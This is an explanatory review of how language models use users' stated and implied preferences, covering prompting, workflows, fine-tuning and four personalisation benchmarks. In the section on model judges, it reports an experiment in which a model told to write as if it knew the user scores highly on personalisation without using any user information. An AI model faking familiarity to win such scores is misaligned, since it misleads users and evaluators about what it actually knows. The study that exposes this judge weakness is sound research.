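# Getting language models to use a user's preferences from context: prompting, designed workflows and fine-tuning

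## What the task is and where the four strategies act

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and a single model serves many people who want different answers to the same question. Personalisation means trying to give each person an answer that suits them. It can draw on ratings, purchases or a form the user fills in at the start, but the most convenient source is the conversation itself. People state their preferences or reveal them indirectly, and they expect later answers to take those preferences into account.

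*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that illustrates most of the problem. A user mentions that they don't like jazz. Many turns later, after discussing other things, the user asks what to do in New Orleans, without mentioning music or repeating the preference. The usual suggestion is an evening in the jazz clubs, which suits most visitors but not this one. A good answer leaves out the jazz and suggests something else.

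### What the model receives and what it stores

Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly three-quarters of a word. The prompt is the text the model receives for one answer, and the context window is the limit on the combined length of the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current main models, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* compares this to three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Within a conversation, each new prompt contains all the earlier turns and the latest message, so the remark about jazz is still in the prompt when the user asks the New Orleans question, as long as the conversation fits in the context window. A new conversation starts without the remark unless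 the application adds it.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning changes some or all of them by training the finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A user's dislike of jazz can therefore be stored as text in the context window or as a change in the weights.

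### Preferences that users state and preferences they show

A preference is explicit when the user states it outright, as in "I don't like jazz." An implicit preference has to be inferred. Zhao and colleagues use two implicit forms. In the first, the user reveals the preference by choosing among options. For example, the assistant might suggest a jazz club, a comedy night and a food market for a free evening, and the user turns down the club and picks the market. In the second, the user reveals the preference in one sentence of a four-to-eight-turn conversation about something else.

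*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions between the ways users reveal a preference. A user may state it directly, either on its own or within a longer conversation about a related everyday subject, and both count as explicit. A user may also avoid words like "prefer" and "dislike" and instead ask who on earth can sit through a forty-minute saxophone solo. The hardest preferences to infer are those that emerge only across sessions, as when a user happily plans a jazz festival in one conversation and grumbles about it in another, and neither conversation alone is enough to establish the preference.

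### Four abilities

Zhao and colleagues name four abilities that the task requires. The first is preference inference, which means working out the preference from what the user said or did. Without it, a model might assume that the user's rejection of a jazz club applied only to that evening. Long-context retrieval is the ability to find the preference again after thousands of tokens about tax forms and broken printers. Preference following means producing an answer that fits the preference. A model can fail at this alone, for example by acknowledging that the user doesn't care for jazz and then recommending a jazz brunch.

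The remaining ability, which they call personalisation proactiveness, is using the other three without being asked. It is easy to overlook because the obvious test, asking about a preference directly, doesn't measure it. A question like "What music do I dislike?" directs the model to the right part of the history. "What should I do in New Orleans?" doesn't, so a model could answer the first question perfectly and still recommend jazz clubs to a user who dislikes jazz.

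### Notation

Let q be the user's present question and H the history, meaning everything the user and the assistant said before q. Let z be the user's actual preference. Nobody observes z, and the model has only the traces of it in H. R(q, y; z) is the satisfaction that a user with preference z would get from answer y to question q. The letter z follows *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which uses it for the unobserved context behind a person's judgements. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar function with the user's identity in place of z.

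*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives R a concrete form. The user's stance on each dimension where people differ is a number from −1 to 1, and each answer is rated on the same dimensions. R is the sum of each stance multiplied by the matching rating. If a user's stance is −0.9 on jazz and 0.5 on food, an evening at jazz clubs that rates 1 on jazz and 0.2 on food scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. A cooking class that rates 0 on jazz and 1 on food scores 0.5. The survey also notes that a stance can shift with the context. This is one reason the formula includes q, since the user may be asking on behalf of a father who loves jazz.

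Since z is hidden, the best answer is the one with the highest expected satisfaction, given the evidence:

y* = argmax over y of E[ R(q, y; z) | H, q ]

When the user states a preference explicitly, the expectation is nearly trivial because H leaves little doubt about z. Rejecting the jazz club could mean at least two things, that the user dislikes jazz or that they dislike late nights. A daytime cooking class fits both readings, so it is a better suggestion than a late blues bar.

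A language model samples y from a probability distribution over texts, p(y | H, q), which its weights determine. It does not explicitly carry out this calculation. The four strategies are ways to get answers with high R from the model. One alters nothing, and the others alter the prompt, the steps around the model, and the weights, respectively.

### The jazz example under each strategy

The unaided model receives the history and the question and nothing more:

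y ~ p(y | H, q)

The model's input contains the remark about jazz, the unrelated turns and the question about New Orleans. If the model recommends a jazz club, some ability failed even though the information was in the input, and the answer alone may not show which one.

A prompt adds an instruction s:

y ~ p(y | H, q, s)

The simplest instruction is a reminder, a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. Zhao and colleagues place theirs directly after the question and ask for an answer consistent with the earlier discussion. The reminder mentions no specific preference, so a developer can attach it to every question from every user. It removes most of the need for proactiveness but leaves inference, retrieval and following to the model. Longer prompts add worked examples, such as one in which a vegan asks for dinner recipes and gets a suitable reply. An instruction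 could also state the preference itself, such as "this user dislikes jazz", but a person or program must first extract that fact from H in a separate step.

A workflow consists of such steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines workflows as systems in which models and tools run along code paths laid down in advance, and contrasts them with agents, in which the model itself directs the process. In the notation, a workflow first computes a shorter text m and then answers from it, or adds it to the full history:

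m = g(H, q) or m = g(H), then y ~ p(y | m, q) or y ~ p(y | H, m, q)

The choice between g(H, q) and g(H) matters because only g(H, q) can use the question to select from the history. Retrieval takes this form. A search component compares the New Orleans question with past turns and copies the most similar ones into the prompt. It can still miss a relevant turn, since "I don't like jazz" and "what should I do in New Orleans?" have almost no words in common, and the link between them is that New Orleans is known for jazz.

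Written memory is of the form g(H). The system writes a note about the user as conversations arrive, before it sees the next question. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the model writes it down, and on Thursday the application inserts the note ahead of the first message of a new conversation. For the jazz user, the note might say "dislikes jazz; enjoys food markets". The system then doesn't need to search the long history for the preference, but if the note-writing step left it out and the model answers from m alone, the model can't use it.

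A workflow can also check and revise the answer instead of processing the history. The model drafts a New Orleans plan, a second call checks the draft against the user's stated tastes, and a third rewrites it. The draft and the criticism together make up m. Zhao and colleagues call this self-critic and test it alongside their prompting methods, but it is a workflow by Anthropic's definition because it uses a fixed sequence of model calls.

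Fine-tuning leaves the input alone and changes the model. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the weights after training, the unaided model is p(y | H, q; θ) and its fine-tuned successor is

y ~ p(y | H, q; θ′)

With fine-tuning, the user types the same words and the application adds nothing, but a successfully tuned model produces a plan without jazz. All four strategies can be combined freely. A developer can fine-tune a model, give it a written memory and append a reminder. This is convenient in practice, but it makes it hard to tell which strategy produced the result.

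### What the training fits

Fine-tuning can mean either training a model to use whatever preferences appear in the context or storing a particular person's preferences in the model's weights.

Shared fine-tuning teaches a model to consult the user's history, H. Each training example consists of a history, a question and an answer that suits the user in that history, and the examples come from many users with conflicting tastes. Because the right answer changes from user to user, the model has to use H to fit the data. After training, all users, including new ones, share the same weights θ′. If the history said "I love jazz" instead of "I don't like jazz", the same model should recommend jazz clubs. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model this way on answers it had written with a reminder, then tested it without the reminder. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the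 model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its simulated users mostly reveal their preferences implicitly.

Per-user training produces separate weights for each person. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, describe the usual division of labour. A first stage trains on data from many users, so that the model learns the task. A second stage takes one user's history, treats each past record as a training example and fits an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the rest of the model stays frozen. If ω is this user's adapter, the answer comes from

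y ~ p(y | q; θ, ω)

and H need not be in the prompt at all, although an application may include it. The dislike of jazz now resides in ω. Suppose the user comes home from New Orleans converted. With shared fine-tuning, one new sentence in the history is enough to record the change, though the model must still give it precedence over the old one. With a per-user adapter and no history in the prompt, someone has to train ω again.

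Some methods combine shared and per-user training. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) shares nearly all the trained parameters across users and fits only eight numbers for each person. Like fully per-user methods, it stores something about the user outside the text the model reads.

Both kinds differ from the ordinary preference training that developers use to make assistants helpful in general. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model r(q, y) learns to predict their choices:

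P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂) )

Here σ is a function that turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high r. The rater's own taste, z, does not appear in r, so an answer gets the same score for every user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one. The reward model scores the two replies about equally, and neither user gets what they want.

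*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward learned in such training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average satisfaction, so it is slightly wrong to say, as people often do, that such training fits the model to the average rater. Suppose 100 raters compare two New Orleans plans, one with jazz and one without. Eighty mildly prefer the jazz plan, with a satisfaction of 1 against 0 for the other plan. Twenty loathe it, at −10 against 0. Average satisfaction with the jazz plan is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is worse than the other plan's 0. But the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is, and the jazz plan wins 80 per cent of them, so the reward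 model ranks it first.

Ordinary preference training can still take H into account. Raters can judge an answer within its conversation, and one who sees "I don't like jazz" a few lines earlier may well give a lower score to an answer that suggests a night at jazz clubs. With enough examples like this, the model can pick up some habit of consulting the history as a by-product. Shared fine-tuning trains that habit deliberately, by choosing examples in which the right answer depends on what the user said earlier.

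## How preference use is measured, and what the scores can hide

A real user's satisfaction, R, depends on a preference z that nobody can observe, so researchers choose a preference first, write a conversation in which an invented user reveals it, and then ask the model a question whose best answer depends on it. A set of such questions with a fixed scoring rule is called a benchmark. Most of the evidence for comparing the four strategies comes from four benchmarks, and a score means something different on each.

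### Four benchmarks

PrefEval, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, contains 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question, on 20 everyday topics such as travel and shopping. Each preference is expressed in one explicit and two implicit forms, which makes 3,000 test cases. The preference normally opens the conversation and the question ends it. Between them, the researchers insert up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They wrote the questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference, as in the example of jazz and New Orleans.

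The model under test either picks one of four options or writes a free answer. Free answers go to a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. The judge here, Claude 3 Sonnet, checks separately whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges a preference, invents one, and is helpful. The four yes-or-no results combine into four error types.

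| Error type | What the judge finds | A New Orleans example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-unaware violation | The answer violates the preference and never mentions it | A list of jazz clubs |
| Preference hallucination violation | The answer violates the preference and credits the user with a false one | "Since you love brass bands, start with the jazz clubs" |
| Inconsistency violation | The answer states the right preference and violates it anyway | "You don't like jazz, so try a jazz cruise" |
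| Unhelpful response | The answer violates nothing but offers no useful suggestion | An apology for not knowing the user's tastes |

An answer with none of these errors counts as correct. It doesn't have to mention jazz, so a model that happens to suggest a swamp tour passes even if it did not use the conversation history.

RealPref, from Guo and colleagues, has 100 synthetic users, each with a biography and 13 preferences. Ten of the preferences appear in the conversations, in versions that range from a direct statement to feedback scattered over several sessions. The other three must be inferred from those ten. For example, someone who wants bullet points in work emails would probably like a meeting summary in outline form. A user's own conversations come to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, and unrelated chat brings the total to as much as 247,000. The researchers can vary the distance between preference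 and question without changing the total length by placing this chat among the user's conversations or after them.

RealPref also uses "implicit" in a stricter sense than PrefEval. Guo and colleagues point out that a PrefEval user with an implicit preference may ask for a gluten-free snack because of a severe intolerance, which comes close to stating the preference outright. Scores for implicit preferences on the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

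RealPref's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gives each free answer three scores from 1 to 5. Alignment measures whether the suggestions fit the preference. If the user rejects jazz, a plan with only jazz gets a 1, a plan with some jazz gets a 2, and a plan with no jazz gets at least a 4. If the user merely prefers blues to jazz, a plan with both gets a 3. Quality measures whether the answer is useful. Awareness measures whether the answer mentions the preference and gets it right. A plan that leaves out jazz without mentioning the preference would probably get a 1 for awareness, while a plan that misstates the preference gets a 2. A prompt that gets the model to talk about the user's tastes can therefore raise the awareness score without improving the plan.

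*PersonaMem-v2* covers 1,000 personas with more than 20,000 preferences, and its test set has 5,000 questions that a model can answer freely or by multiple choice. Most of its users reveal their preferences while asking for something else, such as help polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat. Conversation histories run to 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 with added conversations about programming and mathematics. Some messages express another person's tastes, and some users change their minds or ask the assistant to forget a preference. Some preferences also go against the stereotype for the persona's background, which helps to distinguish models that used the history from models that guessed.

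*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, focuses on preferences that change. It has 4,245 five-option questions about 360 simulated users, whose six-month histories average 163,000 tokens. In 59 per cent of the questions, the preference has changed since the user first expressed it. The change follows a life event, which the user mentions without saying what they now want.

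One of these users is a restaurant owner who, after a breakup, likes to be comforted with stories. After several more events, including a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, her preference shifts to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The options are a story, a three-step plan, some questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips and gentle reassurance. All five suit the occasion, but only the plan matches her current preference. The story matches her earlier preference, so a model that chooses it can be identified as having failed to update. Without that option, a model that failed to update the preference could give the same wrong answer as one that lost track of it.

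### When the options give the answer away

Multiple choice needs no judge and takes little compute, but the right option can stand out. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a user who finds gym routines monotonous asks how to stay active. Three options are a gym class several nights a week, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule. The fourth, dropping in on community dances, is the odd one out even to someone who knows nothing about the user. This problem is hard to avoid when the preference is a dislike, because every wrong option has to contain the disliked thing.

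RealPref therefore also has true-or-false questions, which show a single option and ask whether it would suit the user. To see how much the options revealed about the answers, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both kinds of question without any history. It got 56.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, against 25 per cent for guessing, and 54.6 per cent of the true-or-false questions, against 50 per cent for guessing.

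A small correction makes the two results comparable. Suppose a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right. Then

score = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

This gives k ≈ 0.42 for multiple choice and k ≈ 0.09 for true-or-false. Most of the giveaway came from comparing the options.

Li and colleagues discarded questions that models could answer without the user's full history. Five models tried each candidate question without it, and a question was kept only if all five got it wrong. Of 45,006 candidates, 4,245 (9.4 per cent) were kept. If the models had guessed independently at random, about a third would have been kept (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the models must often have found clues in the options or in the conversation around the question.

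This filter removes every question on which a common default answer happens to be right and keeps many on which the default is wrong. A new model that has similar habits and makes little use of the history will keep choosing the default, and can score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Ten of the 25 models in the main test scored below that level. Four of the 25 had also served in the filter, which put them at a particular disadvantage. When the researchers accepted questions that only three of the five filter models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. A HorizonBench score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would fail an ordinary user. Comparisons within the benchmark, such as accuracy on changed versus unchanged preferences, are safer.

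The benchmark's other main measure, the share of wrong answers that pick the user's outdated preference, needs more caution. It averages 29.2 per cent, against the 25 per cent expected if errors fell evenly on the four wrong options. But three models wrote the questions, and the share is 38.2 per cent on those by OpenAI's o3, 25.7 per cent on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all of the excess comes from the o3 questions, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. Models may follow old preferences more often in those histories, or o3 may have made the old option more appealing regardless of the history.

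*PersonaMem-v2* also filters its questions, and only about 30 per cent of those generated passed. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, three copies of a GPT-5 model judge the free answers, and GPT-5 models are among those tested. A model from another company is therefore scored partly on how well it matches GPT-5's version of a personalised answer.

### What a model judge rewards

Free answers avoid the odd-one-out problem, but their scores depend on the judge. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested whether a judge could mistake the appearance of personalisation for actual personalisation. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts twice, first normally and then under an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. It had no information about any user. Another model rated how personalised the answers were, nominally on a scale from 1 to 10.

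When the judge had no description of the user, answers with faked familiarity averaged 8.89 and ordinary ones 1.90. When it received a description of a randomly chosen person, the averages fell to 1.78 and 0.81, so describing the user reduced the reward for faking but didn't remove it. The paper doesn't explain how an average can fall below the bottom of the scale.

The same judge gave the faked answers a lower score for overall quality, 6.46 against 8.06, so better writing doesn't explain this result. But polish did affect personalisation scores. A much smaller Qwen model, which also knew nothing about the users, scored 16 to 30 per cent lower than the larger model. A strategy that makes answers more fluent, or adds phrases like "since you enjoy food markets", could therefore score higher on a loosely worded measure of personalisation without serving the user any better.

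Spohn and colleagues reduce the problem by asking about ten narrow traits, such as how casual or elaborate an answer is, and reversing scores at random. With probability one half, a score s becomes 11 − s. An answer written without knowledge of the user then has an expected score of

½s + ½(11 − s) = 5.5

whatever the judge's bias. In their experiment, both models' ordinary answers, the faked answers and a set written in a warm tone all averaged between 5.40 and 5.52. The APM benchmark applies the same idea to its users. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next, so a method can't succeed through stereotypes about what enthusiastic people like. This works for style, where either end of a scale can be right for somebody.

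The judges in PrefEval and RealPref are less open to this kind of error because their instructions include the actual preference and specific criteria. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen judgements by hand and found 5 per cent of them wrong. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between their judge's scores and human scores on 100 answers, although the human scorers were contributors to the project. Judges this accurate can separate strategies that differ by tens of points, but a gap of two or three points is less certain, particularly if the judge makes more mistakes on one strategy's answers than on another's.

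Zhao and colleagues also compared their two formats across six models, five methods and 12 conversation lengths. Accuracy on free answers and multiple choice correlated at 0.73, so one format accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other (0.73² is about 0.53). Multiple choice is good enough for a first comparison of strategies, but it can easily put two similar ones in the wrong order.

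HorizonBench uses no judge, but its answer key is correct only if the life event implies the new preference. Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, and asked which of five possible preferences the user now held. Across 60 questions, the majority chose the intended preference on 86.7 per cent, and all three annotators chose it on 70 per cent. People might therefore dispute the key on about one question in eight. Nobody has measured human accuracy on the full task, since each history is about as long as a 400-page book.

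### Counting shared words

Benchmarks for personalised writing often avoid judges by comparing the model's text with one the user wrote. LaMP (2024), the best known, has seven tasks, including tagging films and writing headlines as a particular person would. LongLaMP extends the approach to longer texts. Research on per-user adapters often reports results on such benchmarks.

For generated text, the usual score is ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words two texts have in common. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, a common form of the score is

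F = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference answer is "Skip the jazz clubs and take a cooking class." The answer "Visit the jazz clubs and take a cooking class" shares eight of its nine words and scores 16/18, or 0.89, even though it recommends the jazz clubs. "Try the food markets in the morning" is a good suggestion, but shares only the word "the" and scores 2/16, or 0.125.

Word-overlap scores make sense when the aim is to imitate someone's writing, although they can miss a good imitation that uses different words. They work poorly for assistants, because users read the answers rather than write them. In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants*, Mok, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 100 answers from each of four models with a personalised reference answer. The human evaluators rated Llama highest, by a small margin, but it scored lowest on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap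 measure. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that the model with the highest overlap score may not be the one people rate highest.

### What invented users leave out

The preferences in all four main benchmarks come from models or from people working with models. This makes an answer key possible and protects privacy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users created this way may lack the complexity and unpredictability of real people, and that a finite list of topics can't cover every language and culture. They also leave out preferences that depend on circumstances, and signals such as a thumbs-down on an answer.

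An answer can also match a recorded preference without satisfying the user. A real person who dislikes jazz might make an exception for one night in New Orleans, or might tire of hearing about the dislike in every reply. An invented user has no reaction to the answer, so the benchmark substitutes agreement with the record for R.

Li and colleagues collected some human evidence by following 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before an event they had planned and again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This is close to the 15 per cent chance of changing preferences that the researchers gave their simulated life events. But 87 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40. The study also informs only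 how often preferences change and by how much. Models still invented what the simulated users came to prefer and how they talked about it.

The benchmarks also differ in the kinds of conversation they cover. Emotional support, shared storytelling and romantic conversation make up about three-quarters of the occasions in HorizonBench, a mix based on data about how people use AI companions, whereas the users in *PersonaMem-v2* mostly want help with practical tasks. A strategy that does well with one group may not do as well with the other. In all four benchmarks, most questions have an answer that depends on the user's preference. Many questions in ordinary use don't, but a model would lose nothing on these tests by bringing up the user's dislike of jazz in reply to a question about tax forms.

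## What a model does with preferences when nothing is added

When a user mentions jazz and later asks about New Orleans, an unaided model has no indication that the earlier remark is relevant to the question. Models from 2024 rarely used such remarks unless the question came almost immediately afterward.

### Models of 2024

The models that Zhao and colleagues tested followed an explicit preference about 80 per cent of the time when the question came soon after it. With five turns of conversation in between, accuracy was below 30 per cent. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most models were below 10 per cent, and by 300 turns all of them were close to zero. Among the newest models of the time, only OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, did much better. On questions about where to eat while travelling, it got 50 per cent right after ten turns,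 compared with 7 per cent each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it fell to 14 per cent after 300 turns.

The multiple-choice results suggest that the models had not lost track of the preference. In that version the user asks for the option that fits their preference, which prompts the model to look for one. The best of six models got 74 per cent right with the same 3,000 tokens of conversation. The odd-one-out problem explains some of this, and could explain all of the weakest model's 42 per cent. But 74 per cent is well above the 56 per cent that a model scored on RealPref's options without any history, so the best model probably found many preferences that it would not have followed in a free answer.

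The errors in the free answers fit this explanation. After ten turns, the typical mistake was a preference-unaware violation, such as a bare list of jazz clubs. Of the four abilities the task requires, proactiveness was most clearly missing.

### Length, position and wording

Guo and colleagues tested seven newer models on RealPref, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were well ahead of the other five in free answers, but their lead was much smaller when the models only had to judge options. On a sample of the true-or-false questions, GPT-5 mini got 81.5 per cent right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9 per cent. After correction for guessing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could work out about 36 per cent of those answers. It therefore had access to a fair number of preferences but was much less likely to use them when writing its own answers.

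Both GPT-5 models' scores for awareness, alignment and quality fell by a statistically significant amount each time the researchers lengthened the history, from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. Moving most of the unrelated chat to the end, with the total still at 142,000 tokens, lowered the scores again. The distance between the preferences and the question therefore matters separately from length, at least for these two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores also fell as the history grew, but moving the chat had no consistent effect on them.

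Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no consistent decline with context length, but this probably isn't an advantage. Guo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models don't retrieve preferences when they write freely, and a model that already fails to use the preference at 2,000 tokens has little room to get worse at 142,000.

The same pattern appears when the wording varies. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best when the user stated the preference directly, less well when the statement came up in the middle of a related conversation, and worst when the preference was implicit. Whether the implicit preference took the form of a rhetorical question or of feedback scattered over several sessions made no significant difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did significantly better with direct statements than with the other forms, which were about equally hard for them. For Llama 3.3 70B and the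 larger of two Qwen3 models, wording made no consistent difference.

Models also did worse on the preferences that users never expressed but that follow from others.

### Is the problem length or inference?

A model can fail to use a preference because it doesn't find the relevant remark in a long history, or because it finds the remark but doesn't infer what it implies. *PersonaMem-v2* cut the programming and mathematics from its histories, shortening them from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, and found no significant gain in accuracy for six OpenAI models. With the shorter histories, GPT-5-Chat still answered only 45.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 46.2 per cent of the open-ended questions correctly. Models that reason before they answer, such as GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, did best, and the paper concludes that inference is the bottleneck.

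This conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the deleted text, such as debugging sessions, was the easiest kind to ignore when looking for someone's taste in food. The remaining 32,000 tokens were the user's other personal conversations, which were full of other preferences, so the relevant remark could still be hard to find.

Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, ran a stricter version of the test on newer models. They took 180 multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark and gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 the full 32,000-token history, no history, or only the snippet that reveals the preference (about 1 per cent of the text). They told the models to choose the response that best fits the user, so this test doesn't measure proactiveness.

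| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Full history | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the revealing snippet | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Both models gained 15.6 points when they received only the snippet, so irrelevant personal history does hurt performance. But removing that history eliminated only a net 28 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and 34 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, since GPT-5 wrote the answer key, but inference still looks like a larger problem than irrelevant history on this benchmark.

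In a test on RealPref, Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only the conversations that express a preference and asked it direct true-or-false questions about that preference. It answered 95.2 per cent correctly even for the hardest kind, where the evidence is feedback scattered over several sessions. The same model did poorly when it had to write free answers from a long history.

The two benchmarks probably disagree because they hide preferences differently. A RealPref user might try the gym, give up, enjoy a dance class and later ask how to stay active, so the evidence and the question are both about exercise. In one question that Hayashi and Shin describe, a user asks how to treat fine lines and uneven skin tone, and the correct answer recommends synthetic skincare over Ayurvedic remedies. The evidence is a passage of descriptive writing in which the user reaches for a serum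 in a frosted bottle and reflects on being drawn to modern formulations despite the appeal of heritage remedies. A model could treat that passage as text to edit and overlook what it shows about the user.

### Stereotypes and other people's tastes

The skincare preference also goes against the stereotype for the user's background. On *PersonaMem-v2*, accuracy averaged over all the models and both history lengths was 48.9 per cent for preferences that fit the stereotype, 41.6 per cent for neutral ones and 33.0 per cent for those that go against it. A model that relied only on what users said should do about equally well on all three if the evidence is equally clear. The 16-point gap suggests that when the models didn't infer a preference from what the user said, they often used assumptions about people like the user.

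This makes average accuracy a misleading guide for an unusual user. A model that uses nothing from the conversation may still give good recommendations to someone from New Orleans who loves jazz, but it gives worse ones to someone from New Orleans who can't stand it, because that user's preference is only in the history.

Models scored lowest when they had to recognise that a preference belonged to someone else. They got 17.5 per cent of these questions right, compared with 42.1 per cent when the preference was the user's own. For example, if a user asks for help translating a message in which her sister raves about a jazz festival, the model should not conclude that the user likes jazz. The 17.5 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options, but its spread of 11.7 points is too wide to establish that models do worse than chance. A score reliably below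 chance would mean that models tend to choose the wrong person's preference.

Accuracy also varied by subject. It was 44.7 per cent for preferences related to therapy and 32.9 per cent for those related to physical health and medicine, where a wrong assumption could do more harm than in a restaurant recommendation.

### Preferences that have changed

A superseded preference is one the user no longer holds. On *PersonaMem-v2*, accuracy was 35.4 per cent for preferences that change over time and 40.1 per cent for stable ones, but the first figure varied so much that the difference may not be real. HorizonBench gives clearer evidence.

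Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested, with 52.8 per cent of the questions right. Every model was less accurate when the preference had changed, but by an average of only 2.7 points. The models averaged only 27.9 per cent on unchanged preferences, so failing to update adds to a larger problem on this benchmark. The filter also keeps the scores low.

All 25 models chose the user's old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options, and the difference was statistically significant for 23 of them. Li and colleagues use the term "belief-update failure" for answering according to a preference the user no longer holds. However, most of the average excess comes from the questions that o3 wrote.

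The researchers then tested a simpler explanation, that the models had forgotten the newer evidence. If so, shorter histories should help. They used a separate set of histories of about 95,000 tokens, in which the user had expressed the tested preference within the previous two weeks. Accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, to 31.4 per cent, but accuracy on changed ones was 5.7 points lower, a wider gap than before.

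Repeating the new preference didn't reliably help either. In about two-thirds of the histories, the user expressed it more often than the old one. On the o3 questions, average accuracy was 20.8 per cent in those histories and 34.4 per cent when the old preference came up more often. We would expect the opposite if models followed the more frequent preference. On the questions by Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was slightly higher when the new preference came up more often.

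Stating preferences explicitly made little difference to overall accuracy. Average accuracy on the o3 conversations was 27.9 per cent when the researchers rewrote them with explicit preferences, 27.0 per cent with the original wording and 26.4 per cent with implicit wording. OpenAI's reasoning models chose the superseded preference in 28.7 per cent of their errors, and its other models did so in 29.9 per cent of theirs.

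### The matched-evidence test

To separate finding the evidence from drawing the right conclusion, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and varied only the history. They gave two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, three versions of each:

1. The full history, with a median length of 117,000 tokens.
2. Only the relevant conversations, with a median of 5,300 tokens. These were the ones in which the user expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference.
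3. The same relevant conversations, plus one sentence from the user stating the change. For the restaurant owner, it would say that since the event she wants step-by-step plans.

The final conversation, the question and the five options were the same each time.

| History | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose superseded preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose superseded preference |
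|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and stated change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing about 95 per cent of the text helped neither model, so finding the right conversations was not the problem. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change then raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models could make some use of the change when told about it, but often failed to infer it.

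An extra sentence might help simply by drawing attention to the life event. To check this, the researchers tested 195 of the questions with an irrelevant sentence in the same place, in which the user mentions clearing out an email inbox after the event. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy stayed almost the same, so its earlier gain came from the content of the sentence stating the change. Gemini 4 Argon gained 4.6 points from the irrelevant sentence, although the margin of error extends to zero. Its accuracy was only 5.6 points higher with the sentence stating the change than with the irrelevant one, so the evidence for belief-update failure is much stronger for GPT-6 Astra.

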